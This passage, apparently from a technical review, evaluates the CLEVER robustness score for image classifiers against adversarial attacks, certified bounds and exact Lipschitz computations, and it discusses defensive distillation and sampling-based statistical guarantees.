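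| MNIST, convolutional | 0.987 / 1.504 | 1.227 / 2.005 | 1.257 / 2.377 |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.330 / 1.542 | 1.340 / 2.240 | 1.532 / 2.644 |
| MNIST, bounded ReLU | **1.583 / 1.404** | **2.565 / 1.923** | **3.312 / 2.349** |
| CIFAR-10, one hidden layer | **0.599 / 0.262** | 0.597 / 0.673 | 0.620 / 1.123 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.123 / 0.188 | 0.146 / 0.372 | 0.156 / 0.836 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.220 / 0.296 | 0.307 / 0.624 | 0.347 / 2.065 |
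| CIFAR-10, bounded ReLU | 0.052 / 0.152 | 0.103 / 0.303 | 0.140 / 0.407 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.234 / 0.287 | 0.466 / 0.595 | 0.524 / 0.628 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.134 / 0.212 | 0.299 / 0.647 | 0.357 / 0.767 |
| MobileNet | 0.144 / 0.190 | 0.439 / 0.603 | 0.617 / 0.837 |

The average score is below the average distortion in 28 of the 33 cells, and often not far below it. With a random target, for example, the score is between a third and nine tenths of the distortion on every network except the MNIST one with bounded ReLU. The average untargeted scores, which cover only the eight smaller networks, are all below the attack's average distortion.

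### What the five other cells prove

An average score above the average distortion proves that at least one score is not a valid lower bound. If every score $s_i$ were at most the distortion $d_i$ for the same image, the average score could not exceed the average distortion.

The averages also limit how few scores can be false. CLEVER caps each score at 5, and every distortion is positive, so no single image can contribute more than 5 to the excess. If a share $\varphi$ of the $n$ images have $s_i>d_i$, then

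$$\bar s-\bar d=\frac1n\sum_i(s_i-d_i)\le 5\varphi .$$

For the MNIST network with bounded ReLU and the least likely target, the excess is $3.312-2.349=0.963$, so at least 19 per cent of the scores are false. The same calculation gives at least 12 per cent for a random target. The real shares are probably higher, because these minimums would be exact only if every false score were 5 and the matching distortion were near zero, which would be unusual.

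No such inference works in the other direction. Inception-v3 has average scores below the attack's for all three targets, yet many of its individual scores are false. Weng and colleagues counted the ImageNet images whose 2-norm score exceeded the Carlini–Wagner distortion:

| Network | Runner-up target | Random target | Least likely target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 15% | 23% | 25% |
| ResNet-50 | 1% | 2% | 4% |
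| MobileNet | 0% | 2% | 4% |

They describe the score on the last two networks as "a strict lower bound of these two attacks" for over 96 per cent of images. This compares the score with the size of the perturbations the attacks found, and the minimum distortion may be smaller.

None of the 33 average scores exceeds the 2-norm distortion found by the weaker attack, the iterative fast gradient sign method, and neither does any individual ImageNet score. With that attack alone, the experiment would not have refuted any score in the 2-norm. An attack stronger than Carlini and Wagner's could show that more scores in the tables are false, but it could not undo any existing refutation.

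In the $\infty$-norm, one of the 33 averages is too high. On the CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average score for the runner-up target is 0.014, while the sign attack's average distortion is 0.013. Weng and colleagues report no false scores in this norm for the ImageNet networks, but the smallest attack strength they tried was 0.01, and the sign attack's average distortions on those networks range from 0.010 to 0.015. The scores average between 0.001 and 0.003, so this attack could hardly have shown them to be false even if they were several times too large.

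Carlini and Wagner had also designed an attack for the $\infty$-norm. On their own sample of images, it changed Inception-v3's prediction with an average distortion of 0.006 in what they call the average case, about half the 0.012 that the sign attack needed for a random target. But 0.006 is still three times the average CLEVER score of 0.002, so even the stronger attack provides no evidence that the scores in this norm are too high on average.

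### Small gaps

Weng and colleagues present the results as support for CLEVER. They say that the score is accurate for most images and that, where it is too large on Inception-v3, it exceeds the attack's distortion by "a fairly small amount." A plot of the gaps for a random target supports this for most images. They also propose treating a large gap between the score and the known attacks as a possible sign that a better attack exists.

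This is a fair case for CLEVER as an estimate. The score used no attack, yet it came within a factor of about three of the distance found by a very good attack on networks with millions of weights, for which no useful certificate was available in 2018. An error of a few hundredths matters little to a designer who wants a rough idea of the distance to the boundary, but an adversarial example inside a certified radius makes the certificate false, however small the error.

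Weng and colleagues also read the small positive gaps as a sign that the Carlini–Wagner attack is nearly optimal. That would follow if the scores were lower bounds, because the minimum distortion would then lie between the score and the attack's distortion. But even the exact Lipschitz constant normally gives a radius smaller than the minimum distortion. A score very close to the attack's distortion can therefore also mean that CLEVER has underestimated the Lipschitz constant, which inflates the score and partly offsets that pessimism. The comparison can't separate these explanations, so a small gap doesn't show that the attack is nearly optimal.

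### Slopes and sample sizes

CLEVER did far better than the older slope method of Wood and Zhang, but this was easy to do because slopes work so badly in high dimensions. Weng and colleagues ran the older method on the eight smaller networks, and its average estimate exceeds the attacks' distortions for every network, norm and target. In the 2-norm, the uncapped averages are between 2.3 and 22 times the Carlini–Wagner distortion. One $\infty$-norm average is 5.3, although no pixel can change by more than 1. They left the method out of the ImageNet experiments because they had already found it ineffective.

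Weng and colleagues' rule is to add batches until the score stays roughly the same. This rule flagged only one network, the MNIST network with bounded ReLU. More batches improved its estimate, but even with all 500, its average scores are above the attack's average distortions for every target.

The two networks with one hidden layer are harder to reconcile with the stability rule. Their scores were among those that barely changed, and their batch maxima passed the goodness-of-fit test for every image. But for the runner-up target, both networks' average scores are higher than the attack's average distortion, and on CIFAR-10 the average score is 2.3 times as large. More batches would not have helped, because the scores had already settled at values that the attack showed were too high.

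On both networks, the score is almost the same for all three targets, while the attack's distortion is two to four times as large for the least likely class as for the runner-up. This could be because the sampling missed a steep region or because the experiment mishandled the targets. The paper doesn't discuss the pattern.

Saturation is a more natural explanation for bounded ReLU. A bounded unit has zero gradient once its output reaches the upper limit. Nearly all of CLEVER's samples lie at a distance of about five from the image, where more units may have reached that limit, and this would make the sampled gradients smaller than those near the image. The slope estimates fit this explanation. On MNIST, they are three to five times larger with bounded ReLU than on the ordinary convolutional network, although the attack finds slightly smaller distortions.

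### Ranking networks

A score may rank networks correctly even if it is useless as a bound. Spearman's rank correlation measures agreement between two orderings, from 1 when they are identical to −1 when one reverses the other. For a random target and the 2-norm, the correlation between the eleven networks' rankings by CLEVER score and by Carlini–Wagner distortion is 0.84, which supports Weng and colleagues' claim that CLEVER aligns with attacks.

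Most of that agreement comes from differences between the data sets, since the MNIST networks tolerate much larger perturbations than the others. Within each data set the picture is mixed:

| Networks | By attack, most robust first | By CLEVER, most robust first | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | distilled, convolutional, bounded ReLU, one hidden layer | bounded ReLU, one hidden layer, distilled, convolutional | −0.6 |
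| CIFAR-10 | one hidden layer, distilled, convolutional, bounded ReLU | the same | 1 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50, MobileNet, Inception-v3 | Inception-v3, MobileNet, ResNet-50 | −1 |

Three or four networks are too few for a correlation to mean much, and for the other two targets the ImageNet rankings differ only by a swap of two adjacent networks. On MNIST the rankings disagree for every target. A designer choosing between networks for the same task needs a reliable ranking within one data set, and the 2018 results give little reason to rely on CLEVER for that.

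CLEVER scores and attack results can disagree about whether a defence works, as they did for bounded ReLU on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, adding bounded ReLU to the convolutional network lowered both the scores and the attack's distortions, so the attack's results support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that the defence was ineffective. On MNIST, the attack's distortions also fell, by 1 to 7 per cent depending on the target, but the scores rose by 60 to 163 per cent. Weng and colleagues concluded from the scores that the defence had made the network more resilient, but the attack's results count against that conclusion.

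Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, used CLEVER as one of several robustness measures for 18 ImageNet models from seven families. Five of the six authors had also worked on CLEVER. They ran attacks on 1,000 images per model but computed CLEVER scores for only 100 of them, because the scores take longer to compute, and averaged the scores for each model. Their main finding, which comes from the attacks, is that the distortion needed for a successful attack grows roughly linearly with the logarithm of a model's classification error, so the more accurate models were easier to fool.

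They also found that success rate is a poor guide to robustness for some attacks, which count as successful only if the target class wins by a fixed number of logit units. Models differ in the range of their logits, so the same margin is harder to reach on some models than on others. One such attack almost always failed on a small MobileNet, although that model was among the most vulnerable when measured by the distortion needed to fool it. CLEVER avoids this problem because it divides the margin by the size of its gradient, so multiplying all the logits by a constant leaves the score unchanged.

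### Defensive distillation

The same property matters for defensive distillation, which raised the CLEVER score on both data sets. This defence trains a first network with a softmax whose inputs are divided by a temperature $T$:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{f_i(x)/T}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)/T}} .$$

A high temperature spreads probability over several classes, so an image of a 7 might get 80 per cent for "seven" and 20 per cent for "one". A second network with the same architecture then learns these probabilities instead of the plain labels, again at temperature $T$. The second network runs at temperature 1 after training.

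Defensive distillation looked excellent in early tests. On MNIST, the success rate of one attack fell from 91 per cent at $T=1$ to about 0.5 per cent at $T=100$. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also worked against the fast gradient sign method.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, found that the attacks were failing for a superficial reason. Training at temperature 100 makes the logits about a hundred times larger, and the average sum of their absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482. At temperature 1, logits this large saturate the softmax, and its gradients round to zero. After dividing the logits by $T$ and making two smaller changes, they reached the target class on 96.4 per cent of images by changing an average of 36 pixels. The same attack, which they had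 tuned for the distilled network, succeeded 86 per cent of the time on an ordinary network and changed an average of 45 pixels.

Carlini and Wagner's stronger attacks succeeded on every image. Distillation increased the average 2-norm distortion from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, where 0.60 is a typical change of under three levels out of 255 per pixel value. Carlini and Wagner still judged that distillation added almost no value. On MNIST, the distance to the nearest adversarial example they found was almost uncorrelated with the distillation temperature (−0.05).

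The large logits did not make the CLEVER scores misleading. With distillation, the average score for a random target rose by 9 per cent on MNIST and 110 per cent on CIFAR-10, while the Carlini–Wagner distortions that Weng and colleagues measured rose by 12 and 68 per cent. Both the scores and this strong attack indicate that distillation moves the boundary outwards somewhat, but they do not support the much larger effect that the early attacks had suggested.

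The scores can't establish that a network is secure. Weng and colleagues wrote that the higher scores showed the defended networks were "indeed made more resilient", two years after Carlini and Wagner had broken defensive distillation. A reader who saw only the scores might take them as an endorsement of the defence.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports certified radii, which are proved lower bounds on the minimum distortion, for three versions of an MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 units. For random targets and distortion measured in the $\infty$-norm, the average radius was 0.022 without a defence, 0.038 with distillation and 0.173 with adversarial training. A larger certified radius doesn't strictly prove a larger minimum distortion, because the bound may be tighter on one network than on another. But the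 nearly eightfold increase from adversarial training is far larger than the increase from distillation.

### Later comparisons

The same paper computed CLEVER scores for eight fully connected networks in three norms. All 24 average scores are between 39 and 77 per cent of the attack's average distortion. The paper labels both CLEVER and the attacks "uncertified".

In the follow-up that introduced the second-order score, Weng and colleagues also ran the Carlini–Wagner attack. On the CIFAR-10 network with tanh units, they report average distortions of 0.101, 0.264 and 0.310 for the runner-up, random and least likely targets. The first-order scores are about a fifth of the attack distortions on this network and about two thirds on DenseNet-121 without input transformations, so no fixed factor converts a CLEVER score into an attack distance. Weng and colleagues don't count false scores for individual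 images, and the results on Inception-v3 had already shown that such averages can hide many.

Studies outside image classification have used the score to judge defences. *Adversarial attacks and defenses on ML- and hardware-based IoT device fingerprinting* (2022) applied distillation and adversarial training to a model that identifies individual devices, and set CLEVER beside a measure based on the fast gradient sign method:

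| Model | CLEVER, untargeted | CLEVER, targeted | Empirical robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0056 | 0.0218 | 0.0616 |
| Distilled | 0.0058 | 0.0239 | 0.0613 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.0045 | 0.0210 | 0.0648 |
| Both | 0.0052 | 0.0240 | 0.0639 |

The adversarially trained model ranks last on both CLEVER measures and first on the attack measure, so the choice of measure can change which defence appears best. These figures don't establish which ranking is right, because the differences are small and a one-step attack is a weak test.

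### Robust accuracy

Researchers now mostly measure robustness by robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly when an attack may perturb each input by up to a fixed size $\varepsilon$. *RobustBench* (2020) ranks models by this measure on a public leaderboard, using AutoAttack. AutoAttack combines two gradient attacks on different losses, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) found that AutoAttack already dominated recent evaluations.

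True robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly and whose minimum distortion exceeds $\varepsilon$. Attacks give an upper bound on this share, and certificates give a lower bound. The share of correctly classified images with a CLEVER score above $\varepsilon$ could be too high or too low. If it exceeded the accuracy under attack, some scores would have to be larger than the image's minimum distortion.

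Like other attacks, AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples and so overestimate robustness. *RobustBench* describes a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4 per cent, which AutoAttack cut to 18.5 per cent. Running Square Attack from 30 random starts instead of one cut it further, to 7.4 per cent. The leaderboard's maintainers responded by adding a warning that appears when Square Attack lowers the accuracy more than 0.2 percentage points below the gradient attacks' result. Such a drop suggests that the gradients are misleading, and CLEVER has no equivalent check.

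The 2021 critique objects instead that the standard $\infty$-norm budget of 8/255 is unrealistically large and makes the attacked images easy to detect. The budget can also affect rankings. *GREAT Score* (2023) found a rank correlation of 0.95 between AutoAttack rankings of CIFAR-10 models at budgets of 0.3 and 0.7. The paper proposes a newer attack-independent measure, based on margins over generated images, which after calibration had a rank correlation of 0.8 with the RobustBench ranking. Like the agreement reported for CLEVER, this supports using the measure to compare models but doesn't show whether any single value is a bound.

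Accuracy under attack was still the usual measure of robustness in 2025 and 2026. The ballot study by Mahmood and colleagues used it. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) also uses it, measuring the drop in accuracy under a one-step and an iterative gradient attack at three budgets. The intrusion study also reports a "CLEVER score" for each class of traffic, but computes it as an average distance, so its values are not evidence about the sampled Lipschitz estimate.

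## What comparisons with exact and validated Lipschitz constants show

An attack can refute a CLEVER score by finding a smaller distortion that changes the prediction, but failing to find one doesn't show that the underlying Lipschitz estimate is accurate. The theorem's bound is usually below the smallest distortion that changes the prediction, so the estimate can be far too low without pushing the score above that distortion. In the first one-variable example, the true constant is 100 and the prediction flips near 0.307. An estimate of 3.4 would be 29 times too small, but it would give a score of 0.294, which no attack could refute because it is still below 0.307.

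Comparing the estimate with the true constant exposes such errors, and the result doesn't depend on how good an attack is. But it requires a reference value, and the methods that compute one only work on small networks. The comparison also tests only the score's derivation, since a score can be a valid lower bound even if its Lipschitz estimate is too low.

### An exact constant for small networks

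Jordan and Dimakis computed their reference values with LipMIP, which solves a mixed-integer program, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Once we know which units of a ReLU network are on, the gradient is a fixed product of weight matrices. LipMIP gives each unit a variable that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, ties these variables to the input with linear constraints, and uses a solver to maximize the gradient norm. For almost every ReLU network with a single output, such as a margin, it returns the exact local Lipschitz constant for perturbations in the 1-norm or the $\infty$-norm. The running time is exponential in the worst case, as their inapproximability theorem suggests, but stopping the solver early still gives a sound upper bound.

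They compared LipMIP with seven other methods. One test used 20 networks with three hidden layers of 20 units, which distinguish 1s from 7s in MNIST, and 20 cubes of half-width 0.1 for each network. The other used networks with ten inputs, trained on synthetic data, and the whole unit cube. CLEVER had its full 512,000 gradients, while a simpler estimator took the largest of 1,000. These are the average errors in the estimated constant, for perturbations in the $\infty$-norm:

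| Method | Guarantee | MNIST | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest of 1,000 random gradients | lower bound | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | none | −37% | +28% |
| LipMIP | exact | 0 | 0 |
| LipLP (LipMIP without the whole-number condition) | upper bound | +39% | +362% |
| Fast-Lip (bounds each partial derivative) | upper bound | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP (semidefinite programming) | upper bound | +114% | +39% |
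| SeqLip (a layer-by-layer heuristic) | none | +120% | +99% |
| Product of the layers' constants | upper bound | +213% | +997% |

If the estimated Lipschitz constant is 37 per cent too low, the margin divided by it is 59 per cent too large. CLEVER used 512 times as many gradients as the simpler estimator and also extrapolated from them, but on MNIST this closed only about an eighth of the gap between the simpler estimate and the true constant.

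A calculation for a first-layer unit whose 784 weights all have the same size suggests why. The largest possible shift in this unit's input, which occurs at a corner of the cube, is 48 times the shift at a typical random point. Even the largest shift among 512,000 random points is usually only about a tenth of the largest possible. Many units that could switch on or off somewhere in the cube therefore never do so in the sample, and the steepest gradient may occur only where several of them switch together.

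On the ten-input networks, CLEVER's estimates were 28 per cent too high on average. A sampled gradient norm can't exceed the true constant, so the overestimates must come from the extrapolation. Overestimates are safe, but the average doesn't show whether the estimate was high enough for every network.

For perturbations in the 1-norm, CLEVER's estimates were on average 13 per cent too low on random networks with 16 inputs. On MNIST, they were 38 per cent too low for balls of radius 0.1 and 27 per cent too low for balls of radius 0.2. For the synthetic data, the table lists an error of zero for CLEVER and 4.18 per cent for LipMIP. All the errors are measured against LipMIP, so its own error should be zero. The two rows are probably swapped, which would mean that CLEVER was about 4 per cent too high.

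The sound bounds were often further from the true constant than CLEVER's estimates, but they were always above the true constant. A user can therefore compute several of them and keep the smallest, which is still a sound bound. In the table above, the smallest would be LipLP's bound on MNIST and LipSDP's on the synthetic data, each on average 39 per cent above the true constant.

CLEVER wasn't always faster either. On the MNIST balls in the 1-norm, LipMIP took less than 5 seconds on average, while CLEVER took 7 seconds at radius 0.1 and 23 seconds at radius 0.2. For networks this small, there is little reason to estimate the constant instead of computing it exactly. CLEVER is meant for networks that LipMIP can't handle, where nobody can check its error against LipMIP's exact value. Extrapolating from small networks is risky, since Jordan and Dimakis found that the estimators' absolute errors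 grew with training and with network width.

### An outlier during training

CLEVER can fail even on a network with a single input. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh et al., 2022) describes a method called lipDT that returns an interval proved to contain the local Lipschitz constant. It computes with intervals and rounds their ends outwards, so rounding errors can widen the answer but can't make it wrong. To narrow the interval, it splits the input region into smaller boxes. With $d$ inputs, each split turns one box into $2^d$, which limits the method to about ten inputs when it needs to split. Its running time grows almost linearly with the depth and width of the network.

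Zhou and colleagues trained ReLU networks with one input and one hidden layer on eleven data points, and tracked the Lipschitz constant over inputs from −5 to 5 during training. CLEVER's estimates were on average about 1 per cent below the validated values. But for the network with 3,000 hidden units, CLEVER returned about 127 at epoch 251 and less than 4 at every other epoch they plotted, up to epoch 2,500. lipDT showed that the true constant at epoch 251 was 2.4456, so CLEVER's estimate was 52 times too high. Without that value, the jump could have been mistaken for a real change, because training is randomized.

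No gradient norm in the sample can have been larger than 2.4456, so the error must have come from the fit. Zhou and colleagues don't give a cause. With only one input, nearly every batch may have contained a point from the steepest linear piece of the network. The batch maxima would then be almost identical, and a fit to nearly identical values is numerically unstable.

A user who compared the fitted endpoint with the sampled maximum would have noticed the gap and had good reason to suspect an error. But a gap alone doesn't prove one, because CLEVER should also produce a gap when it correctly extrapolates to a peak that the sample missed. An underestimate may come with no warning, because a steep region that every sample misses affects neither number. CLEVER errs in both directions, and users can't tell from its output alone which estimates are wrong.

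### Rounding errors in the reference

LipMIP is exact in theory but runs in floating-point arithmetic, and Zhou and colleagues found a region where rounding makes its answer wrong. The network is random, with two inputs and two hidden units, and the region is a square of half-width $10^{-7}$ around the point where both units switch. Four linear pieces meet at that point. Their gradient norms, computed from the published weights, are 0, 0.041, 0.282 and 0.323, so the true constant is 0.323, which lipDT also returns.

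LipMIP and Fast-Lip both returned 0.041, which is 87 per cent too low, although Fast-Lip is supposed to give an upper bound. CLEVER returned 0.282, the second-largest of the four norms. The first coordinate of the point is about −4.83, and single-precision numbers of that size are $4.8\times10^{-7}$ apart, more than twice the width of the square. If the programs used single precision, they could hardly distinguish one point of the square from another.

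Zhou and colleagues chose this square deliberately, and the errors disappeared once they made it large enough. On an MNIST network with a cube of half-width 0.001, LipMIP's error was less than one part in ten million, so rounding is very unlikely to explain the 37 per cent gap between CLEVER and LipMIP on cubes a hundred times wider.

CLEVER was also almost exact on the cube of half-width 0.001, with an error of about three parts in ten million. lipDT closed its interval there without splitting the cube, which suggests that the gradient is constant across it. If so, sampling any one point would have been enough. Accuracy on such a small region is therefore not evidence that sampling can find a steep part of a larger one.

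### Certified radii and exact distortions

In their 2018 paper on Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip, Weng and colleagues compared CLEVER with certified radii and, on small networks, with exact minimum distortions. Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip both start by bounding the input to every unit over the whole ball, which identifies which units are always on, which are always off, and which could be either.

Fast-Lip uses this information to bound the gradient. In a network with one hidden layer, let $W_{ik}$ be the weight from pixel $k$ to unit $i$, and $v_i$ the weight from unit $i$ to the margin. The partial derivative for pixel $k$ is the sum of $v_iW_{ik}$ over the units that are on. Let $C_k$ be the part of this sum from units that are always on. Among the undecided units, let $P_k$ be the sum of the positive terms and $N_k$ the sum of the negative ones. Then, everywhere in the ball,

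$$\left|\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_k}\right|\le\max\{|C_k+P_k|,\;|C_k+N_k|\}.$$

The $q$-norm of these bounds is a sound upper bound on $L$. It is usually larger than $L$ because it combines the worst case for each pixel, and these may not all occur at the same input. For deeper networks, Fast-Lip repeats the argument layer by layer, and the excess builds up.

Fast-Lin bounds the margin from below with a linear function instead of using a Lipschitz constant. It gets this function by enclosing each undecided ReLU between two parallel lines. The minimum of a linear function over a ball has a simple formula, so a binary search can quickly find the largest radius at which this minimum is still positive.

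For the exact distortions, Weng and colleagues used Reluplex, a solver that can handle MNIST networks with fewer than 100 units. These are averages over 100 images with random target classes, in the $\infty$-norm:

| Network | Fast-Lip | Fast-Lin | CLEVER | Exact distortion | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 20 units each | 0.0270 | 0.0309 | 0.0428 | 0.0777 | 0.0806 |
| 3 layers, 20 units each | 0.0142 | 0.0229 | 0.0385 | 0.0682 | 0.0811 |

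CLEVER's average scores are 55 and 56 per cent of the exact distortions, and Fast-Lin's certified radii are 40 and 34 per cent. Weng and colleagues conclude that CLEVER is a good estimate and close to the true minimum, but gives no certificate. "Close" overstates the agreement, since the scores are little more than half the true value, but CLEVER did come closer than either of their certified methods.

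An average score below the exact distortion doesn't validate the Lipschitz estimates, because the theorem's bound is conservative and can stay below the exact distortion even when the Lipschitz constant is underestimated. Suppose that CLEVER's constants for the two-layer network were 37 per cent too low, the average in Jordan and Dimakis's MNIST test. The correct constants would then have given an average score of about 0.027 instead of 0.0428, and both are well below the exact distortion. The averages also don't show whether any single score exceeded the exact distortion for its image.

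In the 2-norm, a slower certified method based on linear programming gave a larger average radius than CLEVER on the two-layer network (0.918 versus 0.843). On a network small enough for this method, a user can get both a proof and a larger radius.

Reluplex can't handle the networks with 1,024 units per layer, so CLEVER can only be compared with bounds on them. In the $\infty$-norm, CLEVER's average score is 2.3 times Fast-Lin's certified radius on a two-layer network, 3.2 times on a three-layer network and 9.6 times on a deeper one. The ratio grows mostly because Fast-Lin's radius falls by almost three quarters from the first network to the last, while the attack's distortions stay between 0.129 and 0.148. On the last network, the average minimum distortion is between the certified 0.008 and the attack's 0.130. CLEVER's 0.079 is inside that range, so these averages neither confirm nor refute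 it.

### Bracketing the true constant

The largest gradient norm in a sample does prove something, because it is a lower bound on $L$. Together with a sound upper bound, it brackets the true constant:

$$\max_i\|\nabla g(x_i)\|_q\;\le\;L\;\le\;U .$$

CLEVER's fitted endpoint can't serve as either end of this bracket, because it may be above or below $L$.

A lower and an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant together show how much a tighter upper bound could increase the certified radius. Suppose the margin is 1, the largest gradient norm found is 8 and the sound upper bound is 10. The certified radius is 0.1, and no improvement in the upper bound on that ball can raise it above 0.125. The 0.125 is neither a safe radius nor an upper bound on the minimum distortion. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, one of the two calculations is wrong. For example, in the tiny square that Zhou and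 colleagues tested, LipMIP's value of 0.041 must be wrong because a gradient norm of 0.282 was found there.

Random sampling is a weak way to find the lower end, and gradient ascent on the gradient norm often does better when the network is smooth. For $p=2$, the direction in which the gradient norm grows fastest is

$$\nabla\,\|\nabla g(x)\|_2=\frac{H(x)\,\nabla g(x)}{\|\nabla g(x)\|_2},$$

where $H$ is the Hessian. Software can compute this product without building the whole Hessian, at a cost similar to a few backward passes. The search takes a step in this direction, moves the point back into the ball if it has left it, and repeats.

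For example, take the earlier margin with a steep region past $z=1$ in 784 dimensions, and smooth out its kink:

$$g(x)=1.1-0.1\,z-2\ln\!\big(1+e^{50(z-1)}\big).$$

The gradient norm rises from 0.1 at the image to about 100.1 once $z$ is well past 1. In a ball of radius 5, the largest norm among 512,000 random points is typically about 0.12. Gradient ascent from the image moves straight along $z$ and reaches a norm of 100.1 after three steps of length 0.5.

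With the original ReLU kink, the same search would stay at the image, because the gradient norm is constant around it and the search has no slope to climb. The search can choose points using a smoothed copy of the network, as long as it then computes the gradient norms on the original network. Even on a smooth network, the search can stop at a local maximum.

Kinks can also make a supposed lower bound too high. Jordan and Dimakis give the example

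$$2x-\max(0,x)+\max(0,-x),$$

which equals $x$ everywhere and so has slope 1. PyTorch, a widely used deep learning library, takes the derivative of ReLU at zero to be 0, so it returns a slope of 2 at $x=0$. Random points almost never fall exactly on a kink, and Jordan and Dimakis prove that for almost every ReLU network, backpropagation gives a valid generalized gradient even there. But a search that starts from a specially chosen point, such as an all-zero input, should check for this.

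On the MNIST networks that Jordan and Dimakis tested, the largest of 1,000 random gradients was on average 42 per cent below the true constant, and LipLP was 39 per cent above it. These two values bracket the true constant, and the upper is about 2.4 times the lower. More computation can reduce the upper value. On their synthetic networks, where perturbations were instead measured in the 1-norm, the true constant averaged 446. LipLP gave 2,088 in 0.03 seconds. LipMIP gave 485 in 51 seconds when it was stopped once its upper bound and the best value it had found were within 10 per cent of each other, and it took 60 seconds to find the exact answer.

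lipDT produces both ends of the bracket itself. For the network with two hidden units, it started with the interval from 0 to 0.3227. One split raised the lower end to 0.0411, and after the fifth both ends were 0.3227.

The two values being compared must refer to the same constant, and some papers define it differently. *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (Avant and Morgansen, 2021) computes guaranteed upper bounds for image classifiers as large as AlexNet and VGG-16, which are far too large for LipMIP. But it defines the constant using only pairs of points that include $x_0$, rather than all pairs in the ball. This is enough for a certificate, because the proof only uses differences from $x_0$, and the smaller constant can give a much larger radius. In the first one-variable example, this constant is about 4.2 instead of 100, which certifies a radius of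 0.24 instead of 0.01.

A gradient norm of 100 in the steep segment is therefore not a lower bound on their constant. The gradient norm at $x_0$ and the largest slope between $x_0$ and a sampled point are valid lower bounds. The norm of a gradient sampled elsewhere in the ball could exceed their upper bound, even if both are calculated correctly.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* computes sound upper bounds on the local Lipschitz constant in the 2-norm and compares them with the norm of the Jacobian (the matrix of first derivatives) at the centre of the ball, which is a lower bound on the constant. As the ball shrinks, the upper bounds approach this norm, so one derivative calculation and one sound bound determine the constant almost exactly. On the larger balls that useful certificates need, more units can switch, and the norm at the centre may be far below the maximum over the ball.

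## Sampling methods that do carry a guarantee

A random sample can support a guarantee with a known chance of error when the claim is about a frequency, as in an opinion poll. CLEVER instead estimates the maximum gradient norm over a ball, and that maximum can depend on points so rare that the sample is likely to miss them.

*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) defines a statistical guarantee as a claim with a quantitative bound on its error, for when a mathematical proof is too hard to get. It lists Lipschitz estimation by extreme value theory among methods with statistical guarantees, although CLEVER returns its score without an error bound.

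### Violations in a fraction of the ball

Call a point of the ball a violation if the network's prediction there differs from its prediction at $x_0$. If violations fill a fraction $v$ of the ball, then $n$ independent uniform points all miss them with probability $(1-v)^n$. That probability is at most 5 per cent when

$$v\;\ge\;1-0.05^{1/n}\;\approx\;\frac{\ln 20}{n}\;\approx\;\frac{3}{n}.$$

If we find no violation at $n$ sampled points, we can claim with 95 per cent confidence that violations fill less than about $3/n$ of the ball. For CLEVER's 512,000 points, this limit is $5.9\times10^{-6}$.

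The 95 per cent means that, for any network whose violations exceed the limit, at most 5 per cent of runs of the procedure will fail to find a violation. This holds even for networks with masked gradients or no Lipschitz constant. The sample points only have to be chosen independently of the network, since anyone who knew them in advance could design a network whose violations lie between them.

A CLEVER run can provide this guarantee with little extra computation, because backpropagation at a sampled point begins by computing the logits there. The same argument applies to the gradients, so with 95 per cent confidence, the gradient norm exceeds the sampled maximum on less than $5.9\times10^{-6}$ of the ball. But dividing the margin at $x_0$ by the sampled maximum still isn't guaranteed to give a safe radius. The margin falls along a line from $x_0$ to the boundary, and a line has no volume,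 so all of it could lie where the gradient norm exceeds the sampled maximum.

In 784 dimensions, a concentric ball of radius 4.92 fills less than $5.9\times10^{-6}$ of a ball of radius 5. A sampling run can therefore produce no violations even if the network changes its prediction everywhere within 4.92 of the image, except at the image itself. This would matter little if inputs were drawn uniformly from the ball, but an attacker chooses the input and needs only one violation.

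Such claims have the advantage that the number of points needed does not depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs. About 3,000 points without a violation are enough to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that violations fill less than a thousandth of the ball.

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) presents PROVERO, a tool that checks whether violations are rarer than a chosen rate. The paper tests it on 38 models with 3,000 to 50 million hidden units. PROVERO gave an answer for some larger models and perturbations on which ERAN, a tool that tries to prove there are no violations, was inconclusive. The paper describes PROVERO's guarantees as the first sound quantitative ones for models of this size. They concern how common violations are, so they are weaker than a certificate that there are none.

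### Searching for rarer violations

Uniform sampling needs more points as the rate being estimated gets smaller, and claiming a rate below $10^{-12}$ takes about three trillion. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) estimates much smaller rates with multi-level splitting, a method from rare-event simulation.

Let $g$ now be the smallest margin over all rival classes, so that a violation has $g\le0$. The method draws a set of uniform points (10,000 in most of the experiments) and keeps the tenth with the smallest margins. It refills the set with copies of these survivors and moves each copy by many small random steps, rejecting any step that takes the margin back above the survivors' largest. Then it again keeps the lowest tenth. With thresholds $\ell_0=\infty>\ell_1>\dots>\ell_m=0$, the violation rate is

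$$\Pr(g(X)\le0)=\prod_{k=1}^{m}\Pr\big(g(X)\le\ell_k\,\big|\,g(X)\le\ell_{k-1}\big),$$

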